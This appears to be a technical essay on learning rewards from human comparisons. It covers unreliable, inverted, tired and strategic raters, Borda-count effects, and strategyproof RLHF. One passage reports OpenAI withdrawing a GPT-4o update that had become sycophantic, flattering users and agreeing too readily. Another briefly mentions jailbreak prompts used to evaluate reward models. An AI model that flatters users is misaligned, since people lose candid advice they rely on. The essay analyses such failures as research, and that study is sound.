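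Modelling reliability mattered more when the researchers added artificial spammers to the face data. Some clicked at random, some always chose the same side of the screen, and some deliberately inverted their answers. At the highest level, spammers made up 44 per cent of all workers. BoRaEM and two similar methods stayed most accurate throughout, followed by Crowd-BT and FactorBT, while plain Bradley-Terry's accuracy dropped substantially. Suppose honest workers split 80 to 20 on a pair. If 44 per cent of all workers invert such answers, the pooled split is about 54 to 46, and Bradley-Terry estimates almost equal rewards for the two items. A model that also estimates which workers are inverting their answers can correct for them and recover the full gap.

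The methods that estimate reliability have extra parameters to fit, and in simulations without adversarial raters they did worse than plain Bradley-Terry when there were few comparisons. BoRaEM is proven only to come close to the best solution of each round's problem, and the proof assumes rewards between −0.1 and 0.1. In that range, even an ideal rater would pick the better item at most 55 per cent of the time.

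### What selects the sign

As with a single rater, multiplying all the rewards by a nonzero number and dividing every reliability β by it leaves the predicted labels unchanged. To remove this freedom, BoRaEM shifts the rewards to an average of zero and rescales them to a root-mean-square of one after each round, adjusting the reliabilities to match. This still leaves two solutions, not the unique one that Shejole and colleagues claim, because reversing the sign of every reward and every β changes neither the average, the root-mean-square nor the predictions. The guarantee doesn't distinguish the two solutions either, since it concerns only the products of reliabilities and rewards, which are the same in both.

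The starting point, given in an appendix, favours one solution. Every β begins at 0.8 and every reward at zero. All raters then count equally, so the first estimate of the rewards follows the majority, and raters who disagree with it get a lower or negative β. This amounts to assuming that most raters beat chance, which is also how a solution is chosen in the yes/no example, although the paper calls the assumption neutral. The pull towards zero doesn't help choose between solutions, because it treats positive and negative values alike.

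Another experiment in the appendix is hard to reconcile with this account. Shejole and colleagues started every β at values from −1 to 1 and found that starting at β or at −β gave identical performance, which they attribute to the model's symmetry. But by that symmetry, a run started at −0.8 should mirror the run started at 0.8 at every step and finish with the opposite ranking, turning a tau of 0.58 into −0.58. In the main simulations, the researchers drew each β at random from between −1 and 1, so about half the raters tended to pick the worse item. An algorithm that follows the majority should then also reverse the ranking in roughly half the trials, yet the reported scores are high. Something else in the code or the scoring may have fixed the direction, but the paper doesn't explain what.

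If more than half the workers deliberately inverted their answers and everyone labelled equally often, an algorithm that initially treated everyone as reliable would learn the reversed ranking and mark the honest workers as adversaries. The tests with added spammers don't examine this weakness, because they stop at 44 per cent.

### Weighting comparisons instead of raters

Some datasets don't record who gave each label. Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, give a weight w between 0 and 1 to each comparison. If the model's probability for the reported choice is p, the probability of seeing that label is

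wp + (1 − w)(1 − p).

The method treats the label as correct at w = 1, ignores it at w = ½, and treats it as reversed at w = 0. If each rater had a single w for all their labels, the method would become Crowd-BT.

If every label has its own freely chosen weight w, any reward function can fit the labels, because the learner can set w to 1 wherever the label matches the reward function and to 0 wherever it doesn't. Luo and colleagues say that the method works only because most comparisons are reliable. They add a penalty for lowering a weight, so that labels that match the model's predictions, or contradict them only mildly, keep a weight of 1. They also note that negating every label and replacing each w by 1 − w leaves their objective unchanged. Strictly, this is true only of the part that measures fit, since the penalty increases as weights are lowered. The algorithm starts from an ordinary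 fit with every weight set to 1, which leads it to the solution in which most labels are right.

With only one label per comparison, a learner cannot always tell whether a label was flipped, even if it knows the true rewards. Suppose a label is as likely to have been flipped as not. If the rewards of the two answers differ by d, the best possible test is wrong with probability 1 / (1 + exp(|d|)), which is 12 per cent for a gap of 2 and 50 per cent for equal rewards. Finding every flipped label among n comparisons requires gaps that grow roughly as the logarithm of n, which is about 9 for 10,000 comparisons. At that gap, a Bradley-Terry rater with β = 1 would make an honest mistake about once in 10,000 choices.

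When Luo and colleagues fine-tuned a language model on data with 10 to 30 per cent of the labels flipped, their method's win rate did not fall as the share of flips grew, and it was higher than that of ordinary training on the unflipped labels. But these flips were deliberately introduced errors. In real data, a label that strongly contradicts the model may come from someone who holds an uncommon view, and the method can then train the system as though that person had chosen the other answer.

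### A reversed rater or an opposed one

The same problem arises for a whole rater, because someone with β = −1 gives the same labels as a reliable rater with the opposite values, as in Armstrong and Mindermann's pair (−p, −R). If we assume that most raters are reliable, we can determine the direction of the shared rewards, but not whether a rater who labels the opposite way shares them.

Suppose 80 per cent of raters value a long answer 1 point above a short one, 20 per cent value it 1 point below, and all of them choose with reliability β = 1. Together they pick the long answer 64 per cent of the time. Plain Bradley-Terry infers a gap of 0.57 from this, close to the true average of 0.6. A model that fits a separate reliability for each rater does worse. Given enough labels from each person, it assigns β = −1 to the minority, counts their votes for short answers as votes for long ones, and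 infers a gap of 1. The correct gap would be 1, rather than 0.57, if the minority had misread the instructions.

For faces, the people's actual ages show that a rater who reverses the labels is mistaken. A preference task could include questions with known answers for the same purpose. A rater who reversed every label would get them wrong, while one who prefers short answers would get them right. These questions would not identify a rater who misread only the instructions about style.

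Disagreement within a single comparison can be just as ambiguous. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, consider a pair of answers that splits raters 50–50. Every rater may be wavering, half may firmly prefer one answer and half the other, or none may have a preference but the form makes them choose. Anonymous labels look the same in all three cases, but two changes to the form would distinguish the cases.

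| | Everyone wavers | Firm split | Forced choice between equals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two different raters disagree | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| A rater asked twice gives different answers | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| A rater picks "neither" when allowed | 0% | 0% | 100% |

Asking the same rater twice helps measure what Saravanan and colleagues call persistent disagreement, τ. They prove that τ is twice the difference between the rate at which different raters disagree and the rate at which a rater contradicts their own earlier label. In the firm split, this difference is 50 percentage points, so τ is 1. A rater who remembered their first answer and repeated it would seem to hold a firmer view than they do.

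The right response to divided labels depends on the cause. A developer might average the labels if raters are wavering, adapt the system to each user if raters are firmly split, and ask for more information if raters can't choose. In simulations with 512 ordinary labels for each question, a rule that used only those labels picked the right response at close to the chance rate. Adding up to 64 repeated pairs and 64 labels with a "neither" option made it possible to identify the right response reliably. Few real datasets have nearly that many labels for one question.

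Saravanan and colleagues point out that even persistent disagreement may not be about values. A rater who misread the instructions repeats the error when asked again, and so does one who always favours confident answers. Repeating questions would therefore not distinguish the reversed rater from the opposed one.

### Hidden context and Borda count

If a learner ignores these differences and fits one reward function to everybody with Bradley-Terry training, the function ranks answers by their Borda count, provided that the data compare all pairs equally often. An answer's Borda count is its average chance of winning against the others. The name comes from a voting rule that gives a candidate more points the higher each voter ranks them. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove this result in *Distributional Preference Learning* for data with "hidden context", their term for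 anything that affects a rater's choice but that the reward model doesn't receive, such as who the rater is, what instructions they had, or a passing error of judgement.

Suppose raters compare answers A, B and C without error. The table shows what two groups of raters value and the averages we might want the learner to recover.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value to 60% of raters | 10 | 1 | 0 |
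| Value to 40% of raters | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Average value | 6 | 1.4 | 0.4 |
| Average chance of winning | 60% | 70% | 20% |

A beats B in 60 per cent of comparisons and C in 60 per cent, so its average win rate is 60 per cent. B beats A in only 40 per cent but beats C every time, so its average is 70 per cent. The reward model therefore scores B highest, even though A has the highest average value and a majority prefers A to each alternative. Removing C from the dataset puts A ahead of B, although nobody's opinion of either has changed. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, discussed earlier, showed that fitted scores can also depend on which pairs the developers compare.

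No algorithm could always recover the order of the average values from such comparisons. Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a chatbot that advises school students about university. Most of its users come from richer families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US grant for students with low incomes. Suppose 80 per cent of users value other information 1 point more than information about the grant, and the remaining 20 per cent value the grant information 10 points more. Telling students about the grant is then better on average, by 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2 points. If the 20 per cent valued it only 2 points more, telling students about the grant would be worse by 0.4 points. In both cases 80 per cent of users prefer the other information, so the labels are identical, and a reward model trained on them scores the grant information lower.

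Borda count can be at least as good a guide as the average. It replaces each person's value for an answer with the answer's position among all those they might see, so strong feelings count for less. That hurts the poorer students in the example, but it also limits the influence of a small group with extreme preferences. An average also requires one person's 10 points to mean the same as another's, and comparison data alone can't establish a common scale. The two methods generally give the same ranking when hidden context adds the same kind of random noise to every answer, independently.

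Training a language model directly on comparisons doesn't avoid the problem. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) shows that a model trained with direct preference optimization also follows Borda count, and that anonymous preferences are not enough to determine the average reward.

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose giving each answer a distribution of rewards instead of a single score, to detect hidden context. They tested this on a public dataset in which some raters had judged which answer was more helpful and others which was less harmful. The reward model's input didn't include which question a rater had been answering. In one version of the method, the answers' average rewards accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in reward with only the helpfulness labels and 77 per cent with only the harmlessness labels. The figure fell to 53 per cent with both sets together,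 so the method had detected the hidden context.

They also looked at jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a model into a harmful answer. A standard reward model trained on the combined data scored the harmful answer above the safe one for 25 per cent of these prompts. Another version of the distributional method did so for 13 per cent when it scored each answer by a very low point in its distribution. Its accuracy on ordinary questions of helpfulness was 66 per cent, against 68 for the standard model. Scoring low in the distribution helps when a wide distribution reflects a conflict between two aims, but the width can also come from raters who weren't paying attention, and the method does not distinguish between these causes.

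### Types of rater and three-way rankings

A developer might prefer to find the groups of raters and learn what each group wants. In their survey *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, Raheja and Pochhi (2026) state that pairwise comparisons cannot identify the mix of preferences among raters, and that rankings of three or more answers are necessary. They credit this result to Qin and co-authors, but it comes from a 2025 paper by Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis on direct preference optimization with unobserved differences between raters. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) explains that yes/no labels mix the signals of groups with different preferences in a way that the learner can't undo without further structure.

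Suppose each rater has a fixed ranking of A, B and C, makes no errors and labels one pair anonymously. The pairwise labels would still leave out some information about the raters' rankings.

| Raters' rankings, best to worst | Result for every pair | Answer in the middle |
|---|---|---|
| Half A-B-C, half C-B-A | 50–50 | Always B |
| Half B-A-C, half C-A-B | 50–50 | Always A |
| All six orders equally common | 50–50 | Each a third of the time |

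If the system has to give everyone the same answer, B is a natural compromise in the first population, because nobody ranks it last, and A is in the second. Anonymous pairwise comparisons can't distinguish the two populations, however many are collected, but asking each rater to rank all three answers would. With more than three answers, even rankings of every set of three may not fully determine the mix of raters unless the learner can assume something more, such as a small number of types of rater.

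The impossibility depends on not knowing which labels came from the same person. A rater who compares A with B, B with C and A with C has in effect ranked all three. Wu, Xu and colleagues (2015), in *Clustering and Inference From Pairwise Comparisons*, use this link between labels. Their algorithm summarises how often each item wins or loses in each user's comparisons, groups users with similar summaries, and fits a Bradley-Terry model to each group. They prove that it accurately estimates the preferences of almost all users if each of r types supplies about

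r × max(m, n) × log m × (log n)²

comparisons, where m is the number of items and n the number of users. With two equally common types, 1,000 items and 1,000 users, this comes to about 660,000 comparisons per type, or 1,300 per user. The workers who judged faces made about 60 each. Language-model raters also tend to see different prompts, so a developer would need a model of which answers are alike before comparing one rater's choices with another's.

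Errors make groups of raters harder to separate, because a mistaken label from one group can look like a considered label from another. *On the identifiability of mixtures of ranking models* (2022) noted that researchers did not yet fully understand when data determine a mixture of Bradley-Terry raters.

Some raters in the first population answer C-B-A. Even an exact list of types would not show whether these raters want the opposite of what the others want or thought the form asked for the worst answer first.

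## Raters whose labelling changes or is strategic

Methods that estimate a rater's reliability from many labels usually assume that it stays fixed. But raters get tired, change their minds about what the system can do, respond to how they are paid, and sometimes label to get the system they want. Any of these can make a learner rank answers wrongly, even if the rater is more likely than not to pick the better answer in every comparison.

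### A ranking reversed by changing reliability

Suppose A's true return is 2 points above B's, and C's is 1 point above B's. A rater compares A with B on a Friday evening, when β is 0.5, and C with B on a Monday morning, when β is 2. The learner assumes that β is always 1.

| Comparison | True gap | β | Frequency | Gap the learner infers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 2 | 0.5 | 73% | 1 |
| C over B | 1 | 2 | 88% | 2 |

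The learner ranks C above A, although A is better. Collecting more labels on the same days only makes it more confident in this ranking. The learner also cannot detect the error from these labels, because some set of scores always fits two comparisons that have one answer in common.

Comparing A with C directly would expose the error. The learner's scores imply that the rater will pick A 27 per cent of the time, but a rater with any positive β picks A more than half the time. The log-odds then fail to add up as the Bradley-Terry model requires. This comparison shows that A is better than C, but not what went wrong in the other two comparisons.

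Repeating an old comparison under the new conditions shows how much the rater's reliability has changed. If the rater compares A with B again on Monday, they pick A 98 per cent of the time. The log-odds are then 4, compared with 1 on Friday, so the rater is four times as reliable on Monday. Dividing Monday's log-odds for C over B by four gives 0.5, compared with 1 for A over B on Friday. A's lead over B is therefore twice C's, and only the overall scale remains unknown.

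This correction assumes that the day caused the change. If A and B are hard to compare, perhaps because both are long, the rater will pick A 73 per cent of the time on Monday as well, and only the direct comparison of A with C will reveal the mistake. The rater's values might also have changed over the weekend. Repeating several pairs helps check for this, since a change in β multiplies the log-odds of every pair by the same number. If the log-odds quadruple for one pair and halve for another, something besides β has changed.

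### Raters who choose how much effort to make

Pay is one reason why reliability might change. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, model raters who decide how hard to work after seeing the terms of their contract. A rater treats each pair carefully with probability η and otherwise flips a coin. If a careful label favours the first answer with probability p, the rater picks that answer with probability

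ηp + (1 − η)/2.

This is the Crowd-BT formula with a reliability of (1 + η)/2, except that η now depends on the contract. A bonus introduced halfway through a project could therefore reverse a ranking. Take the same returns for A, B and C, and suppose careful labels follow the Bradley-Terry model. At η = 0.5, the rater picks A over B 69 per cent of the time. If the bonus raises η to 1 before the rater compares C with B, they pick C 73 per cent of the time, so C appears better than A.

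The developer cannot observe η directly. An expert could check some of the labels, but a disagreement with the expert may reflect a different preference. Liu and colleagues calculate that on three of four preference datasets, even an ideal test would need roughly 100 to 500 checked labels per rater, because the answers in most pairs are close. They propose showing the rater some pairs twice instead. If a careful rater contradicts their earlier label with probability δ/2, the two labels agree with probability

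1/2 + η(1 − δ)/2.

Liu and colleagues argue that δ should be small, since a committed rater should be consistent over time, and they compare the two methods for several assumed values of δ. But the agreement rate can be used to estimate only the product η(1 − δ). A rater who is careful 60 per cent of the time with a δ of 0.1 and one who is careful 90 per cent of the time with a δ of 0.4 both agree with themselves on 77 per cent of repeated pairs. The first needs a reason to take more care, while the second is inconsistent mostly because they find the questions difficult.

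Close questions can make δ large. A rater who follows the Bradley-Terry model, makes errors independently each time and picks A 73 per cent of the time will contradict themselves on 39 per cent of repeats, however careful they are. Liu and colleagues instead interpret p as the share of a population that prefers the first answer, so each person can have a firm view. A developer who relied on both interpretations would penalise raters for the same inconsistency used to measure the size of their preferences.

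Liu and colleagues study contracts that pay raters either a fixed bonus for passing a threshold of agreement or an amount that rises steadily with agreement. Both leave the developer worse off than if it could observe effort directly. With n repeated pairs, this shortfall shrinks roughly as 1/√(n log n) for the fixed bonus and as 1/n for the rising payment. Going from 100 pairs to 400 would cut it to about 44 per cent of its former size under the first contract and 25 per cent under the second.

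These results depend on careless raters choosing at random. A rater who always picks the longer answer would agree with themselves on every repeated pair and earn the full bonus without reading anything. A consistency bonus could therefore replace random errors, which make preferences look weaker than they are, with a habit that makes the learner infer the wrong preferences.

### Beliefs about what the system can do

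A rater's labels can also change because the agent changes. Under the regret model, the rater judges each decision as if the agent will behave perfectly afterwards. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, propose that raters instead judge each decision by how they expect this particular agent to behave afterwards. In their model, the advantage of an action is the return the rater expects if the agent takes it, minus the return they expect from the agent's usual behaviour in the same state. The probability that the rater prefers one clip to another is the usual logistic function of the difference between the clips' total advantages.

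In one of their examples, an agent chooses between a safe path worth 0 and a risky path. The risky path leads to a second choice, which either wins or loses 10 points. A rater who thinks the agent will make the second choice correctly 90 per cent of the time values the risky path at 8. A rater who thinks it will do so 40 per cent of the time values the path at −2. With β = 1, the first rater almost always prefers the risky path and the second prefers it 12 per cent of the time, though both value winning equally.

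If the learner has the correct values for losing and for the safe path, and assumes that the second rater expects perfect behaviour, it infers that winning is worth −2 points instead of 10. A rater who watched the agent improve from 40 to 90 per cent would also reverse their labels, even though what they want had not changed. As early as 2017, MacGlashan and colleagues reported that whether people reward or punish a learner's action depends on how the learner currently behaves.

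For Dandekar and colleagues, the ideal belief is any belief whose labels lead to the best system that training on the given pairs could produce. They define a rater's disagreement δ as the difference between the return the rater expects from an action and the return expected under an ideal belief. If several beliefs are ideal, they use the one that gives the smallest difference. Their theorem states that a disagreement about one action costs the trained system at most

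δ / (1 − γ),

where γ is the discount rate. With γ = 0.9, a disagreement of 2 points would cost no more than 20. The theorem assumes error-free labels of single steps and a system that learns each state separately and obeys every label.

The bound does not hold under this definition of an ideal belief. In the risky-path example with γ = 0.9, the final 10 points are worth 9 at the start. A rater who expects the agent to choose correctly 51 per cent of the time values the risky path at 0.18 and prefers it. They also prefer winning to losing, so the trained agent takes the risky path and wins, which makes the belief ideal. A rater who expects 49 per cent values the path at −0.18, so the agent learns to play safe. The disagreement is at most 0.36, so the bound limits the loss to 3.6, but the actual loss is 9. The proof works if δ instead measures the difference from what the best trained agent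 would achieve after each action.

Dandekar and colleagues also ran a simulation in which accurate beliefs about the agent usually helped. The agent crossed a grid, gaining 200 points for reaching the goal and losing 200 for falling off a cliff and 1 for each step. It made random moves at a fixed rate. Simulated raters assumed a rate, which could be wrong, when judging its behaviour. The table gives the average return after training.

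| Rate the rater assumes | Agent never moves randomly | 10% random moves | 30% random moves | 50% random moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 7.92 | 3.11 | −4.07 | −8.45 |
| 10% | 3.49 | 1.47 | −4.92 | −10.91 |
| 30% | 1.71 | −0.88 | −3.70 | −8.18 |
| 50% | 3.47 | −0.32 | −4.14 | −7.36 |

The correct assumption gave the highest return in three of the four columns. The exception was when the agent made 10 per cent of its moves at random, where raters did better by assuming it made none. At higher rates, assuming no random moves led the agent to walk too close to the cliffs, but correcting the assumption gained only 0.37 and 1.09 points.

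To test whether beliefs affect real labels, Dandekar and colleagues recruited 259 people to compare videos of a simulated self-driving car. They randomly assigned each person to watch a video of the car driving well, a video of it drifting across lanes and crashing, or no video. Everyone then judged 15 pairs of clips. In each pair, the car drove the same route legally in both clips, but it drove faster and left less room for error in one and drove more cautiously in the other.

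After attention checks and random removals to balance the groups, 46 people remained in each. The researchers averaged each person's answers, using only those given with extremely high confidence. People who had seen the crash favoured the cautious clips more than people who had seen good driving (p = 0.015). The effect was small. For a random pair with one person from each of these groups, the chance that the person who saw the crash was more cautious exceeded the chance of the reverse by 31 percentage points. Neither group differed significantly from the people who watched no video.

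The random assignment is good evidence that the videos changed the labels, though the researchers excluded many participants after assigning them. It is less clear that the videos did this by changing beliefs about the car. People who saw the crash wrote less favourable comments about the car's abilities, according to ratings by GPT-4. But seeing a crash might also make people care more about safety, which would be a change in values, at least for a while. Showing another group a crash by an unrelated driver would help separate the two explanations.

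Dandekar and colleagues suggest telling raters about the agent's limits, or regularly showing them its latest behaviour during training. Raters would then have more accurate beliefs about the agent, but labels from early and late in training would reflect different beliefs. A learner that pooled them would need information on which behaviour each rater had seen.

### Labels meant to steer the system

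Raters who care about the finished system may have a reason to misreport what they want. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, study raters who can label as though they had a different reward function. They call a training method strategyproof if no rater can expect to get a better system, by their own true values, by doing this instead of labelling honestly, whatever labels the other raters give.

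They prove in Proposition 3.3 that two existing methods are not strategyproof. One fits a reward function to each rater and picks the behaviour with the highest total reward. The proof uses an example in which two raters judge answers A and B, with enough labels for the learner to recover whatever rewards the raters imitate.

| | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| True value to rater 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
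| True value to rater 2 | 0.5 | 0 |
| True total | 1 | 0.75 |
| Value that rater 1 pretends to have | 0 | 0.75 |
| Total that the learner infers | 0.5 | 0.75 |

Honest labels lead the system to give answer A. If rater 1 pretends that A is worthless, the system gives B instead, which raises rater 1's value from 0.5 to 0.75 and cuts rater 2's from 0.5 to 0. Under the Bradley-Terry model, rater 1 does this by picking B 68 per cent of the time instead of 56. An honest rater with β = 3 would pick B equally often, so the learner cannot tell from this pair whether rater 1 is exaggerating or unusually reliable. A similar example works against the other method, MaxMin-RLHF, which tries to make the worst-off rater as well off as possible.

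Proposition 3.4 shows that one strategic rater can destroy almost all the value of the result. Suppose ten raters value A about 1 point above B, and an eleventh values B 0.01 points above A. The learner allows preferences of up to about 10 points. If answer B has some feature that nobody cares about, such as an unusual layout, the eleventh rater can pretend to value it at the maximum. With the numbers in the proof, this claim very slightly outweighs the other ten raters, and the system gives answer B. The true total falls from about 10 points to 0.01. (Kleine Buening and colleagues define welfare as an average but use the total in this proof, which changes the size of the loss but not its share of the maximum.)

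The eleventh rater's honest labels would be almost evenly split, while the dishonest ones favour B nearly every time. The dishonest labels would pass a check that showed the same pair twice. The manipulation is so powerful because the method converts each person's label frequencies into a reward gap before adding the gaps together. As a frequency approaches 100 per cent, the implied gap grows without limit unless the learner caps it.

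### The cost of preventing manipulation

Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that with k raters, the worst-case welfare under any strategyproof method is at most 1/k of the best possible. They turn an election into a training problem and apply the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, by which a strategyproof voting rule with at least three possible winners must always choose one particular voter's favourite. If that favourite is worth 1 point to that voter and nothing to nine others, while another answer is worth nearly 1 point to all ten, the rule achieves only about a tenth of the possible total. A version of the theorem for randomised voting rules gives the same limit.

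They avoid this limit by restricting the problem. Their method describes each answer by a list of features, estimates how much each rater values every feature, and takes the median across raters for each feature. If three raters value a feature at −1, 0.5 and 2, the median is 0.5, and it remains 0.5 if the third rater claims 200 instead. The method also allows for uncertainty by judging each behaviour on the least favourable medians consistent with the data.

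The method requires that the system can adjust each feature without affecting the others. The example with two answers fails this requirement, because moving from A to B gains some of one feature and loses all of another. Even when the requirement holds, the method is only approximately strategyproof, because errors in estimating the rewards can create small incentives to misreport. The upper limit on the gain from misreporting shrinks as 1/√n, where n is the number of labels from each rater, so collecting four times as many labels halves the limit. The limit also depends on how well the rater's comparisons cover everything the system might learn to do.

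The welfare lost through estimation errors has an upper bound proportional to k/√n, so doubling the number of raters, k, requires four times as many labels from each, n, to keep the bound the same. Replacing the average with the median causes a further loss, which Kleine Buening and colleagues say disappears as the number of raters grows. In their proof, they overlook populations whose average and median differ. In the earlier example of university advice, the average is 1.2 points in favour of mentioning the grant, but the median is 1 point against, however many people the developer asks.

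### Why error-free labels can be strategyproof

Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, prove what may look like the opposite result. They consider ordinary RLHF, which pools everyone's labels and fits one reward function. As raters' errors disappear, it becomes strategyproof. The result assumes that:

- every rater's values are weighted sums of the same known features;
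- the trained system faces the same mix of paired choices as the raters did;
- it picks each answer with the probability that the fitted model gives, instead of always picking the one with the higher score.

Under these assumptions, the trained system serves each rater exactly as well as a system that answers every question by copying a randomly chosen rater's label. The only choice for a rater who makes no errors is which answer to vote for. Voting for the answer they like less would make the system choose it more often, so they do best by labelling honestly.

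If honest raters make logistic errors, they can gain by exaggerating. In the example of answers A and B, rater 1 honestly picks B 56 per cent of the time and rater 2 picks it 38 per cent of the time, so the system gives B 47 per cent of the time. If rater 1 always picks B, this rises to 69 per cent. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that such raters always benefit from exaggerating further, until each picks their preferred answer every time and can exaggerate no more.

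The two results are compatible, as Wojtowicz and colleagues explain, because Kleine Buening and colleagues study raters whose label frequencies reveal how strongly they prefer an answer. Logistic errors, which become rarer as the preference gets stronger, let the learner measure how much better one answer is than another, but they also let a rater overstate the difference. If the labels are error-free, the rater can't overstate the difference, but the learner can't measure it either.

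Whether raters can gain by lying also depends on how the system uses its scores. In the earlier example of Borda count, raters made no errors and the reward model scored B highest, with an average win rate of 70 per cent against 60 for A, the favourite of the larger group. If the larger group falsely labelled C as better than B, B's average would fall to 40 per cent and C's would rise to 50. A system that always gave the highest-scoring answer would then give A, which is worth ten times as much to this group as B. These raters can therefore manipulate the outcome even without errors. Under the assumptions of Wojtowicz and colleagues, the same lie would also hurt them, because the system would pick C more often when choosing between B and C.

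Strategyproofness also does not protect a minority with strong preferences. A system that copied a random rater would mention the grant to only 20 per cent of students, although mentioning it is better on average. Flipping a coin for each student would do better. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, the loss from copying random raters is almost total. The loss was limited in the four datasets they examined, which covered kidney allocation, food distribution, trolley problems and language-model answers. This was because the datasets generally did not pair a minority with strong preferences against a majority with weak ones.

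### When different people start labelling

Labels can also change because they come from different people. In 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, because the model had become sycophantic, flattering users and agreeing too readily. OpenAI said the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed the changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

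A small change in the weight of a new signal can reverse what a system learns. Suppose the main signal scores a candid answer 1 point above a flattering one, and users' ratings score the flattering answer 2 points higher. If these ratings have a weight of 20 per cent, the candid answer leads by 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4 points. At 40 per cent, the flattering answer leads by 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 points. The trained system would behave differently even though nobody's values or labels have changed.

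Users who click thumbs-up or thumbs-down also have a different task from raters who compare two answers. They judge a single answer in their own conversation, often about their own work, and they choose whether to rate it at all. A learner that treats a thumbs-up as evidence of a better answer ignores these differences. The GPT-4o update suggests that this mistake can affect a widely used product.

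The episode does not show how much the ratings contributed, since OpenAI made several changes at once and thought they might have caused the problem in combination. It also does not show whether users valued flattery, because the same thumbs-up could have come from someone who wanted it or from someone who liked a pleasant answer without noticing that it was bad advice.

Asking paid raters and users to judge the same answers would show how much their labels differ, but the difference could come from the people or from their situation. A developer could find out which by asking some paid raters to judge answers about their own work and some users to judge answers about a stranger's. If both groups favoured flattery only when the work was their own, the situation would explain the difference. The developer would still have to decide whether people are better judges of answers about their own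 work or someone else's.

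## Acting well without identifying the labelling policy

Developers want to know how raters label only so that they can build a system that behaves well. Zhang and Ying (2025), in *Sign-SZPO*, do without this knowledge by asking raters to choose between two versions of the system and following the majority. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, keep every reward function that could explain the feedback and limit the worst loss under any of them. Both methods can work with weaker assumptions about raters than the Bradley-Terry model makes, but neither does well if a rater might follow any labelling policy.

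### Following the majority

Sign-SZPO never estimates a reward function. The system's behaviour depends on a list of adjustable numbers, its parameters θ, and each round of training has four steps:

1. Draw a random change v to the parameters, and create a second version of the system with parameters θ + μv, where μ is a small number.
2. Run both versions to produce N pairs of trajectories, or N pairs of batches with D trajectories in each batch.
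3. Ask raters which side of each pair is better.
4. If most votes favour the changed version, add αv to the original parameters. Otherwise, subtract αv. The number α sets the size of the step.

Suppose a system has two parameters, and slightly raising the first increases its average return by 2 points per unit, while slightly raising the second increases it by 1 point per unit. The change (1, −1) adds 2 − 1 = 1 point per unit, so the raters should vote for it and the system moves that way. The change (−1, 1) loses 1 point per unit, so the raters should vote against it and the system again moves by (1, −1). Both votes raise the return, even though lowering the second parameter is unhelpful. Over many random changes, the unhelpful movements tend to cancel out.

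An unknown increasing link function preserves the order of reward gaps but not their sizes. Sign-SZPO uses only the direction of each gap, so it is protected from some changes in rater reliability, such as the one between Friday and Monday in the previous section. If a tired rater compares both versions of a system on the same day, the votes are noisier but still favour the better version.

How much a majority vote helps depends on whether a rater is right more than half the time. The table gives the chance that the majority is right if errors are independent.

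| Number of votes | Rater is right 55% of the time | Rater is right 45% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 45% |
| 11 | 63% | 37% |
| 101 | 84% | 16% |
| 1,001 | 99.9% | 0.1% |

With the second rater, extra votes make the system more likely to move in the wrong direction. The developer can't tell from the votes which rater they have, because either would produce a clear majority for one version.

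Zhang and Ying exclude the second rater by assuming a link function that always increases with the gap in return, gives each side a 50 per cent chance of winning when the returns are equal, and treats the two sides alike. A rater's habit can break this assumption. Suppose a change makes answers longer and 0.1 points worse, while a taste for length adds 0.3 to the log-odds of the longer version winning. The log-odds in favour of the worse version are then 0.2, so it wins 55 per cent of the votes. Sign-SZPO would keep making answers longer for as long as the habit outweighed the loss in quality.

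### What the convergence result guarantees

The theorem bounds the slope of the average return at the parameters that training reaches. A slope of zero means that no small change would bring a first-order improvement. This could be the best possible system, but it could also be one that only a large change would improve. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, the expected slope is at most

√d × (√(H/T) + 1/(√s × N^¼) + √ε).

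Here d is the number of parameters, H the length of a trajectory, T the number of rounds and N the number of comparisons per round. The slope of the link function at zero, s, is larger for more discerning raters. If two versions differ in average return by less than ε, the votes may fail to identify the better one.

Halving the first term in the brackets takes four times as many rounds, and halving the second takes 16 times as many comparisons per round. The bound also grows with √d, where d is the number of parameters. The networks in the main experiments had about 6,000 parameters, so √d would be 1,000 times as large for a language model with 6 billion. Real training may do much better than this upper bound, but the theorem guarantees little at that scale.

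The best value of μ depends on the link function, which the developer does not know. If μ is too large, the two versions differ too much for the vote to show which small change would help. If it is too small, raters can't tell the versions apart. Zhang and Ying also give a choice of μ that works without knowing the link function, though the bound is somewhat weaker.

### When most votes favour the worse version

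The quantity ε can be large even if raters never make mistakes, because they see individual runs while the developer cares about the average. In an example from Zhang and Ying's appendix, with one of its numbers filled in, the first version of a system always earns 1 point. The second earns 5 points on 16 per cent of runs, 2 points on 20 per cent and nothing on the rest, so it is better on average, with 1.2 points. How often it wins, however, depends on the link function.

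| Rater | Comparisons that the better version wins |
|---|---|
| Never makes an error | 36% |
| Logistic errors, β = 1 | 48% |
| Linear: 50%, plus 10 percentage points for each point of advantage | 52% |

Only the linear rater, the noisiest of these raters, leads the system in the right direction. Its votes reflect the size of each gap, so their average reflects the average gap, while an error-free rater counts a win by 4 points the same as a win by 1.

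Asking more raters about the same pair can make the results worse, because a large panel of noisy raters nearly always picks the run with the higher return, just as an error-free rater would. With linear raters, a developer should therefore use extra votes on new pairs.

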